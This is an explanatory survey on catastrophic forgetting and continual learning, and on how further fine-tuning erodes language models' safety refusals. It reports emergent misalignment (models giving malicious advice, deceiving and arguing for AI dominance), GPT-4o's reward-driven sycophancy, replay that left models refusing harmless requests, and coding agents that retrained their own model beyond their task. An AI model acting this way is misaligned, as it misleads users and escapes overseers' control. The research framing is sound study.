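The shortfall may have occurred because the importance estimates were wrong. To check them, the researchers trained an agent on a single game and added random noise to its weights. Noise that mostly spared the important weights did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the estimates contained some information. But noise confined to changes that should have had no effect did as much harm as noise that merely favoured unimportant weights, which showed that the method was overconfident about which weights did not matter.

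Later tests have had mixed results. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed on shuffled and rotated digits that EWC greatly reduces forgetting, though it slightly slows learning. *Context Channel Capacity* (2026) compared eight methods on another sequence of digit tasks and found that EWC still forgot a substantial amount, while networks that generated a different set of weights for each task forgot nothing.

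### Replay and separate modules

The two main alternatives to EWC are replay, which mixes examples of old tasks into the new training data, and modular networks, which give each task its own weights.

| | What the system keeps | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | An old value and an importance for every weight | Less freedom to learn each new task | The tasks conflict, or the importances are wrong |
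| Replay | Old examples, or a way to generate them | Storage, privacy and extra computation | The examples leave out something that mattered |
| Separate modules | A network or set of added weights for each task | Size that grows with the number of tasks | The system picks the wrong module |

EWC suits small devices because it stores no old data. However, *Sustainable Federated Continual Learning for environmental monitoring*, a review of such methods, notes that penalties like EWC's become ineffective as tasks become more dissimilar. Replay works better on dissimilar tasks because its training loss includes the old tasks directly, but its stored data grow with every task.

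Language models make replay much easier, because they can write their own old examples. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, froze a copy of a model before each new task, generated text from it, and penalised the new model for predicting that text differently:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}+\lambda\sum_y p_{\text{old}}(y)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}(y)}{p_{\text{new}}(y)}$$

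The sum is the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. EWC penalises changes to the weights, whereas this method allows any change that keeps the model's predictions on old material the same.

In one experiment, a very small model learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and a second kind of addition, one after another. With ordinary training, the model forgot the earlier tasks as it learned new ones. With self-generated replay, it forgot none of them. The researchers then taught Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, to a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with about 1 billion weights. They did not have its original training data, so they had the model generate text from only the marker that opens a document. The output included the start of a medical trial report, a piece on Cinderella and some Python code. Replaying text like this almost entirely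 prevented the loss of general knowledge that ordinary fine-tuning caused.

Replay can fail if the model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens of text. At the usual estimate of 2 to 4 bits per weight, a model of that size can store at most about 3 megabytes. Their model could not improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, however strong the penalty.

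Separate modules avoid the problem by adding capacity. They cannot overwrite each other, but they also cannot easily share what they learn. *Online Continual Learning in Acoustic Scene Classification* left them out of its comparison partly because adapting a network's structure takes considerable time. A modern version that takes less computation is the adapter, a small set of added weights that developers train while the rest of the model stays fixed. *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, Kanan, Mundt and colleagues' report on a 2025 seminar of 23 researchers, describes a shift towards such methods. An adapter protects old abilities only if the software can switch it off when those abilities are needed. In one of Marek and colleagues' experiments, a model with its adapter left on learned less mathematics and forgot more than a fully fine-tuned model.

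### Networks that stop learning

The opposite failure is loss of plasticity, which Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), at the University of Alberta, studied in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They used 1,000 categories of photographs to make a long series of tasks, each requiring a network to tell two categories apart, such as cats and houses. For each task, they trained the network on 1,200 images and then tested it on 200 new ones. The tasks did not get harder, so falling scores would mean the network was getting worse at learning.

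On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy had fallen to about that of a linear network or lower. A linear network has no hidden layers and can learn only very simple distinctions. The network's design and the speed of training affected when the decline began, but accuracy fell severely across a wide range of choices.

In a second experiment, a network learned five categories of image, then ten, and so on up to 100. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same images, because its earlier training helped. After 40 categories it fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Forgetting could not explain the drop, because the network had kept training on the old categories.

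A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk by reinforcement learning. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, the robot adapted less well each time. Even when the friction never changed, its reward rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every attempt. Like DeepMind's tree-chopping agent, the robot changed the data it learned from whenever its behaviour changed, even though the floor stayed the same.

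Dohare and colleagues found that several changes inside the networks accompanied the decline. Many units (the network's artificial neurons) stopped responding to any input, so training could no longer adjust them. On 800 shuffled-digit tasks, this happened to up to a quarter of the units, and to about 60% with Adam, a widely used training algorithm. The weights also grew, and the remaining units became more alike.

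Their remedy, continual backpropagation, recycles units that contribute little. It gives each unit $i$ a running score for usefulness,

$$u_i\leftarrow 0.99\,u_i+0.01\,|h_i|\sum_k|w_{ik}|$$

where $h_i$ is the unit's output and $w_{ik}$ is the weight connecting it to unit $k$ in the next layer. After each ordinary training update:

1. The software updates every unit's score and age.
2. It sets aside units too new to judge.
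3. At a very low rate, it picks the least useful of the others and gives it new random incoming weights.
4. It sets that unit's outgoing weights to zero, so that the fresh unit doesn't disturb the network's answers while it learns.

In the 100-category experiment, this replaced about one unit in the last layer every 200 updates. That was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity, and the network was still learning well on the paired photographs after 5,000 tasks. Penalising large weights also helped a lot.

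The software might recycle a unit that responds only to a rare emergency shortly before that emergency occurs, and these tests were not designed to detect this risk. A unit's score falls by more than 99.99% if it is silent for 1,000 updates, so such a unit would look useless most of the time.

### Do large models forget less?

Some results support Chan's view that forgetting matters less in large models because they have more capacity. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) fine-tuned models on some language pairs and tested them on others, and a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights forgot much less than one with 0.5 billion. Marek and colleagues found the same pattern among much smaller models that started out equally good at predicting text, although replay made a larger difference than size did.

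Other results from 2025 and 2026 do not show that larger models forget less. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights to answer science questions. The larger models started with better general abilities, but at every size high accuracy on the new questions came with substantial losses elsewhere. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven models with up to 80 billion weights on legal and medical material and found no consistent link between size and forgetting. Papers even disagree about what one study by Yun Luo and others showed. *RL's Razor* cites it as evidence that forgetting shrinks with size, while *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites it as evidence that forgetting grows.

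The best explanation is probably that larger models have more spare capacity, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't use it. In *Towards Continual Learning* (2026), models of every size lost 30 to 40 points of earlier ability after unconstrained fine-tuning on science data, but larger models kept more when the method constrained the update. Size is also a poor guide to how much capacity is left. Companies often train small models on far more text than would be efficient, because small models are cheap to run, and Marek and colleagues found that a model of fixed size forgets more the longer its original training lasts.

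How much a model seems to forget also depends on what the tests cover. In Thede and colleagues' study, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored slightly better on factual knowledge and following instructions after legal training, but its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%. A developer who checked only the first two would have concluded that the model had forgotten nothing.

The type of training seems to matter more than size. Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce supplied answers. They trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-weight model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and tested each on unrelated abilities. Among copies that learned the new task equally well, those trained by reinforcement learning kept their old abilities almost intact, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning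 lost a lot, especially after training on mathematics.

The reason appears to be that reinforcement learning starts from the model's own answers. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 50% of the time, a second correct answer 10% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. In the ideal case, rewarding correctness can scale up the two correct answers to 83% and 17%. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all use the second answer pushes that answer towards 100%, which is a much larger change for the same score. In a small image experiment, the KL divergence between the old and new models on the *new* task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% for language models. When the researchers chose supervised examples to minimize this divergence, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

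This raises doubts about EWC. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the change in weights multiplied by their Fisher importance, which is close to what EWC penalises, and it accounted for only 58% of the variation in the image experiment. Limiting changes in behaviour may therefore work better than limiting changes in weights. It has a drawback too, since Thede and colleagues found that general penalties on change reduced forgetting only by also reducing the benefit of the new training.

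Giving a model more context may also help. In a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan presented results on in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt alone, as GPT-3 could. Chan hypothesizes that a model that can identify its task from context will need to change only the weights relevant to that task. The context would identify the task, much as a program identified the game for the Atari agent. The abstract describes this mechanism but gives no measurements, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

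Forgetting can also happen in context. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) shows mathematically that tasks in the same context can interfere with each other even when no weights change. More examples of each task reduce random errors, but some interference remains. Kanan and colleagues favour combining the two approaches, so that a model adapts quickly through context and developers periodically train the useful parts into its weights. They still consider it an open question when size alone is enough to prevent forgetting.

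### Protecting the right behaviour

EWC measures how strongly a weight affects a network's answers, regardless of whether the effect is good. It would therefore assign high importance to the weights that the pneumonia network used to recognise hospitals. If developers later retrained the network on data in which the hospital predicted nothing, EWC would hinder the correction. A weight with an importance of 10 would move only 9% of the way to its corrected value, as in the two-weight example. Self-generated replay has the same weakness, because a model's own text reproduces its faults along with its knowledge.

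Chan raises this problem in slides that use the philosopher W. V. Quine's image of beliefs as a web. In this image, experience constantly revises the beliefs at the edge but rarely those at the centre, such as the rules of logic. Chan asks whether EWC or replay could give a model a similarly stable core that includes its values, and whether anyone could ensure that the core beliefs were right.

Even if the old behaviour was good, the method protects it only if the importance estimates are right. In the two-weight example, suppose the second weight's true importance was 10, but the software estimated it at 0.1. EWC would move the weight to 0.91, and the loss on task A would rise by 4.17 instead of 0.08. That is about 50 times as much, but less than half the rise of 10 with no protection.

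Such errors are most likely for behaviour that is rarely needed, because importance is an average over examples. A weight with an importance of 1,000 on one input in 10,000, and none on the rest, has an average importance of 0.1. The sample may also miss the rare input. In the Atari experiments, Kirkpatrick and colleagues estimated importance from 100 batches, or about 3,200 examples at their usual batch size. A situation that occurs once in 10,000 examples has about a 27% chance of appearing in a sample of that size.

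For many purposes, losing rare behaviour is acceptable. In *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent with limited computing power should maximise its long-run average reward, and that forgetting information it will never need again is not catastrophic. The difficulty for safety is that an agent can't easily distinguish information it will never need again from information it hasn't needed lately, such as how to refuse a rare but dangerous request. Developers who use these methods to protect safety training can deliberately include such requests when they measure importance or choose what to replay, but they can include only the kinds they have thought of.

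## Safety training that weakens when a language model is trained further

Further training can weaken abilities that a language model rarely needs, such as refusing dangerous requests. A company's customer-service records, for example, contain thousands of examples of helping and almost none of refusing. A chat model fine-tuned on them may refuse dangerous requests less often, even though nothing in the records is harmful.

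### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of this weakening in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They also trained the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to discuss pictures. Each run used one pass through the data. They then sent the models 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories prohibited by the companies' usage policies, and had GPT-4 score every answer for harm from 1 to 5. The table shows how many answers got the worst score, 5.

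| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others in every case. Training for longer did not necessarily make the model more harmful, probably because an overtrained model also gets worse at answering harmful requests.

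Newer and larger models have the same problem. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) fine-tuned models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights on Dolly, and all three became substantially more harmful.

### Several rounds of training

Companies may train one model repeatedly as their needs change. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law, programming, finance and science in turn. They measured safety as the average of three percentages, for refusing harmful requests, being truthful and avoiding social bias. With ordinary fine-tuning, this score fell from 91.4 to 78.3 after the first subject, then to 61.5, 43.6, 32.7 and 24.9. The drops grew over the first three rounds, from 13 points to 17 and then 18, and Guo and colleagues think they shrank later only because the score was approaching its floor. The order of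 the first three subjects hardly mattered, with scores after all three between 40.5 and 44.9.

Order mattered much more in a later study. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, October 2026) trained two models to write code, summarise German news and answer science questions, in all six possible orders, and counted how many of 240 harmful requests each model complied with. On average, compliance rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral-7B and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama-3-8B. Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order, and was highest when the science questions came last. When they came first, the rate was only 10.4% before training on the other two subjects. A developer who tests only one subject or one order could therefore greatly underestimate how much safety is lost.

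The absolute figures in these two studies are hard to reconcile. In the SafeAnchor study, Mistral-7B starts with a safety score of 88.7. That score is the average of three percentages, so the model must have refused at least 66% of harmful requests, even if the other two percentages were 100. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's study, Mistral complied with more than half of the harmful requests, although both studies used requests from HarmBench. The studies may have used different releases of the model or different graders.

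Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that such choices can reverse the conclusion. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion weights on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 unsafe questions. Safety generally fell during the first two passes through the data and then recovered. The two largest models typically finished about as safe as they began. A Qwen model with 4 billion weights became safer in most cases. After training on school mathematics, it gave harmful answers to 8.5% of the questions, down from 27.0%.

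The same model's rate of unsafe replies appeared to rise to 48.7% after training on multiple-choice science questions. But the model had learned to reply with a single letter, and it often answered the safety questions that way too. The automated grader classified many of these meaningless letters as unsafe. Results also depended on which safety questions were used. After mathematics training, Llama-3.1-8B scored as safer than before on one set of questions and less safe on another.

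Grading errors of this kind could have inflated Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results for orders that ended with science questions. They are unlikely to explain the whole increase in compliance, because it also rose in the orders that ended with code or summaries. Three rounds of training on code alone raised it by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama. It seems that harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals, but by an amount nobody can predict from the data alone.

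### Why refusals are fragile

Researchers have proposed several compatible explanations. One is that refusal depends on very little of the network. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado summarise earlier work that traced refusals in 13 open models to a single direction, meaning one pattern across the numbers that represent a request inside the network. Guo and colleagues found something similar in the weights. They computed how each of 500 safety examples would change the adapters they were training, and on average about eight directions per layer accounted for 90% of the variation in those changes. If so few directions matter, a small change to them from unrelated training could affect refusals of every kind.

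Protecting the original refusal direction does not guarantee safety, however. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured how closely Mistral's refusal direction after training matched the original, where 1 is a perfect match. With one method of preserving safety, the match was 0.976, but the model still complied with 46.7% of harmful requests. With another, the match was only 0.718, but the model complied with 1.0%. *SafeEvo* (2026) also found that several different sets of components could each produce refusal, and that the components involved changed gradually during safety training. A defence that protects a fixed set of components may therefore protect the wrong ones.

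Another explanation, from work that Guo and colleagues cite, is that safety training mainly makes a model more likely to open with a refusal and changes little about what it would write after a different opening. Suppose a model opens with a refusal to 99% of harmful requests and complies with the rest. If fine-tuning on short, direct answers lowers that to 80%, compliance rises from 1% to 20%, even though the model continues from any given opening as it did before.

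Another possible explanation is that models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour, because pretraining uses vastly more text than safety training does. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They measured each training example's gradient, which indicates how strongly it would change the weights, and trained models on different subsets of Dolly. Examples with large gradients left Llama-3.1-8B closer to its pretrained version than examples with moderate gradients did (a KL divergence of 0.51 compared with 0.68) and further from its safety-trained version (0.14 compared with 0.06). Many of the large-gradient examples called for a very short answer where the safety-trained model would have written a long one, which also fits the explanation about first words.

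The evidence that these examples specifically reverse safety training is weaker. Bach and colleagues compared the examples' gradients with the direction from the safety-trained weights back to the pretrained ones. The gradients matched that direction slightly better than those of moderate examples in the last layer, but no better in the middle layers.

The most general explanation is that updates for a new task can oppose those that made the model safe. As with the rotated pictures in test-time training, a small step that reduces the task loss raises the safety loss if the two gradients, $g_{\text{task}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$, point in broadly opposite directions. For example, training on a dataset in which every request gets a direct answer tends to make the model less likely to decline requests. But this opposition is present almost by definition whenever a small step harms safety, so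 the account describes the damage precisely without explaining why harmless data cause it. It is mainly useful for suggesting a defence.

### Emergent misalignment

A model with weaker refusals is easier to misuse, but it still mostly does what users ask. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a stranger effect, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to answer programming requests with code that contained security holes, without warning the user. When the researchers asked about unrelated matters, the models sometimes gave malicious advice, tried to deceive them or argued that AI should dominate humans. The apparent intention behind the code seemed to matter, because similar training did not have this effect when users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class.

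OpenAI's researchers investigated the cause of emergent misalignment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They also found it after training on incorrect answers in many other fields, and during reinforcement learning of reasoning models. It occurred even in models that had never had safety training, so it can't simply be the loss of that training.

The researchers then looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable ideas. Several features for "misaligned personas" became active after the narrow training, and one for a "toxic persona" was especially influential. Strengthening these features made a model's behaviour worse, and weakening them made it better. On this account, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. Training it on bad answers makes it act more like a character who would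 give them, and that character also behaves badly in other situations.

This might take little evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful assistant is initially 1,000 times as plausible as a malicious one, and that the malicious one is five times as likely to write each piece of insecure code without a warning. After five pieces, the odds are $5^5/1{,}000$, or about 3 to 1 in favour of the malicious character. Training does not actually perform this calculation, and the model could instead learn only to write insecure code. The training examples fit both lessons, as they did with the coin and the wall in CoinRun. The calculation also suggests why the purpose of the code mattered, because a helpful assistant would readily write insecure code for a class.

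Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data reversed the misalignment, even when the data had nothing to do with safety. Harmless data can also weaken refusals. The two results are compatible if ordinary helpful answers reinforce the character of a helpful assistant but include few examples of that assistant refusing. Developers would therefore need to test separately for misalignment and weakened refusals. The toxic-persona feature could help detect misalignment, because it distinguished misaligned models from normal ones and sometimes revealed the problem before tests of the model's answers did.

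Later work has mostly supported this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, examined four open-weight models. The narrow training strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Adjusting individual features made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models to nearly normal behaviour. The researchers then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text connected with the features that had these effects, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Such stories are a plausible origin of the features, but finding related documents is weaker evidence than showing that a model trained without them would stay aligned.

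Earlier studies had usually identified the features associated with misalignment in models that were already misaligned, so those features could be a result of the bad behaviour instead of its cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) instead identified a set of directions before any narrow training and compared their effects with those of random directions. This makes it more likely that the narrow training draws on something the model already had.

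Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a misaligned model behaves much worse on some questions than on others, so a short list of test questions could easily miss the ones it answers badly. The original model's internal response to a question, recorded before the narrow training, could partly predict how badly the trained model would answer it. Such predictions could eventually help testers choose which questions to ask.

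### Replaying safety examples

The simplest defence against weaker refusals is to mix safety examples into the new training data. When Qi and colleagues added 250 safety examples to the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the worst kind of answer to 21.8% of harmful requests, down from 31.8% without them. Using 1,000 examples did not improve on this (22.1%), and the model remained far less safe than before fine-tuning.

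Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treated the problem as ordinary catastrophic forgetting, with safety training as the old task and a customer's data as the new one. They trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmless requests that looked dangerous. They then fine-tuned it on mathematics, film reviews or code, using several continual learning methods. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests afterwards.

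| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| Merging the old and new models (MagMax) | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Gradient projection (A-GEM) | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

Dark experience replay stores a few hundred safety prompts $x$ together with $z$, the raw scores that the safety-trained model gave to each possible next word. During fine-tuning, it penalises the new model $f_\theta$ for giving different scores:

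$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert f_\theta(x)-z\rVert^2\right]$$

Learning without forgetting similarly compares the two models' internal signals, but on the customer's own data, so it needs no stored safety examples. Elastic weight consolidation, which protects individual weights, did badly on mathematics and reduced the share of coding problems the model solved from 20.7% to 8.5%. Protecting individual weights also seems to be a poor way to preserve refusals, since Bach and colleagues found that elastic weight consolidation lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average compliance with harmful requests only from 44.2% to 40.2%.

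A customer's data may also include harmful examples, perhaps by accident. When these made up a fifth of the mathematics data, compliance stayed at 3.5% with dark experience replay but rose to 55.6% with learning without forgetting. The latter method compares the models only on the customer's data, so it has no separate examples of correct refusals.

Replay can also make a model too cautious. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado distinguished replay that trains the model on supplied answers, which include refusals of harmful requests and helpful replies to harmless ones, from replay that trains it to copy its original outputs, as dark experience replay does. They mixed 500 safety examples into each round of 5,000 task examples. The table gives averages over three task orders, and the harmless requests were chosen because they resemble dangerous ones.

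| Method | Mistral: complied with harmful requests | Mistral: refused harmless requests | Llama: complied with harmful requests | Llama: refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Original outputs | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

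Training on supplied answers made Mistral much safer than the original, but it then refused two thirds of the harmless requests. Copying the original outputs mostly preserved the model's behavior, including its faults. This also explains why dark experience replay looked so much better in the study by Alssum and colleagues. They had just given their model extensive safety training, so its outputs were worth copying, whereas the original Mistral already complied with half of the harmful requests.

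The models scored similarly on code, summaries and science questions whichever kind of replay Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used. A developer who checked only those scores and the refusals of harmful requests would miss the excessive caution. Using equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, instead of 350 and 150, reduced this caution somewhat. In the two orders tested with the combined method, Mistral's refusal rate for harmless requests fell by 11 to 15 points, while its compliance rate for harmful ones rose by 1 to 6 points.

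### Projecting gradients

If the trouble comes from updates that oppose safety, developers can remove the opposing part. A-GEM does this by computing a safety gradient on stored examples. Whenever the task gradient conflicts with it, meaning that $g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}<0$, the method replaces the task gradient with

$$\tilde g=g_{\text{task}}-\frac{g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{safe}}$$

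For example, suppose a model has two weights, with a task gradient of $(3,-1)$ and a safety gradient of $(0,1)$. Their dot product is −1, so an ordinary step would increase the safety loss. The projected gradient is $(3,0)$, which leaves the safety loss unchanged to a first approximation. It still makes 90% as much progress on the task, since $(3,-1)\cdot(3,0)=9$, compared with 10 for the ordinary step. The approximation holds only for small steps and for the stored examples, so many steps could still add up to a loss of safety. A-GEM is also less reliable when the training data conflict with safety. When a tenth of the customer's data was harmful, compliance rose to between 6.8% and 16.6% in the tests by Alssum and colleagues.

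SafeAnchor extends projection to many rounds of training:

1. Before each round, it identifies the directions in the adapter weights that matter most for 500 safety examples.
2. During training, it removes most of each update's component along those directions, and all of it in the layers where safety matters most.
3. It also penalises changes in the model's outputs on the safety examples.
4. After each round, it tests the model on 200 harmful requests and briefly retrains it on safety examples if refusals have dropped by more than 5%.

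After three subjects, the safety score was 85.2, compared with 43.6 for ordinary fine-tuning, and after five it was 81.6. Ability was slightly lower, averaging 61.4 on the first three subjects compared with 62.7. Most of the safety gain came from projection, since the score was already 82.4 without the output penalty and the retraining. Identifying the safety directions only at the start lowered the final score to 80.1, which is consistent with evidence that the components behind refusals change over time.

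Guo and colleagues also tried making safety examples 10% of the training data, which scored only 64.8. This seems to conflict with Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, who nearly eliminated harmful compliance with a similar share of supplied answers. The two studies took their safety examples from different collections, and examples of refusals may do little to improve truthfulness or reduce bias, which make up two thirds of Guo and colleagues' score. None of Guo and colleagues' eight benchmarks measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, so SafeAnchor might have made models too cautious without the tests showing it.

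SafeLoRA, which needs less computation, leaves training unchanged and corrects the adapter afterwards. It compares a model's weights before and after the model learned to follow instructions and behave safely, then projects the new updates onto the difference. Results depend heavily on the model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that SafeLoRA usually made Llama models safer but less accurate. On one science dataset, the smallest Llama model lost 8 to 9 points of accuracy, while an 8-billion-weight Qwen model became less accurate and less safe. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use projection for the reverse purpose, to stop safety training from damaging a model's general abilities.

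### Choosing which examples to train on

Bach and colleagues' method needs no safety examples. It discards examples with unusually high or low loss from each batch of task data, then trains only on the remaining ones whose gradients are closest to the median. By default it keeps a fifth of the batch. They tested it over four rounds of training, on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests, averaged across the rounds.

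| Model | All examples | A random selection | Moderate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

The comparison with random selection is important because training on less data should do less damage anyway. Limiting the size of every update, without selecting examples, barely helped Qwen2.5-7B (31.2%), which suggests that the choice of examples matters more than the size of the updates. Average task accuracy stayed about the same or improved. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients was even safer, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

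The method needs 51% more computation. It may also work less well when a model has something new to learn, because the examples it discards include those the model does worst on. For instance, if a hospital records diagnoses in an unusual way, the examples that show this might be the first ones the method discards.

### Small models and missing safeguards

Researchers have tested most of these defences only on small models. The results here come from models with 2 to 9 billion weights for dark experience replay, learning without forgetting and A-GEM, 7 billion for SafeAnchor, 1 to 8 billion for SafeLoRA, and 4 to 8 billion for sample selection. The exception is mixing in safety data, which Qi and colleagues tried on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model, though one from 2023.

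Protection may be weaker in larger models. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that the tendency to return to pretrained behaviour grows with size. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* also tested a different defence, which removes weights involved in producing harmful answers before fine-tuning. Measured after fine-tuning on Dolly, the reduction in harmfulness was 88% in the model with 8 billion weights, 59% in the one with 14 billion and 32% in the one with 32 billion. The smallest model came from a different family from the other two, so size may not be the only cause.

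Every defence also depends on whoever retrains the model choosing to use it, and this may be an AI agent. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes coding agents that were asked only to fix a faulty application and sometimes decided to retrain the model that powered both the application and themselves.

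## GPT-4o and Composer: models updated from their users' reactions

Some companies retrain their models on users' reactions. These reactions are plentiful and come from real use, so training on them avoids much of the mismatch between training and deployment. But people don't always react best to what is good for them, and a model that influences its users also influences the data for its next update. OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a programming tool, have each described how they train models this way and what went wrong.

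### The GPT-4o update

In spring 2025, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI updated the model behind it, GPT-4o, every few months, and released one such update over Thursday and Friday, 24 and 25 April. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it pleased users at the expense of honesty or their own good. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. On Sunday OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

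According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains each update partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals that score replies on, for example, whether they are correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

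Some invented numbers show how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for user approval, a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9, and approval has weight $w$ in the total reward:

$$\text{honest: }0.8(1-w)+0.6w\qquad\qquad\text{flattering: }0.6(1-w)+0.9w$$

The honest reply scores higher as long as $w$, the weight of approval, is below 40%. If three changes each add 15 percentage points to $w$, any one or two of them leave it below 40%, but all three bring it to 45%, and training starts to favour flattery.

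Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had deployed a model with such different goals from the ones it wanted. GPT-4o's reward apparently did favour flattery, so this was not goal misgeneralization of the kind seen in CoinRun. In the terms of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the designers had written down the wrong objective.

### Why the tests passed it

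The results of OpenAI's automated tests and A/B test of the new version generally looked good. In the A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged it and its staff had discussed the risk.

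Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the trial had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. But according to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), the team responsible for the model's tone found the new version, labelled "HH", too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Management reportedly approved it because it had won the A/B tests, in which users of HH came back more often. If this account is right, a better test might not have helped, because OpenAI's own staff had already identified the problem.

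The A/B test was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. Training had made the model better at winning users' approval, and the test showed that users approved. A larger trial would only have measured that approval more precisely. The held-out X-rays in the pneumonia study had a similar weakness.

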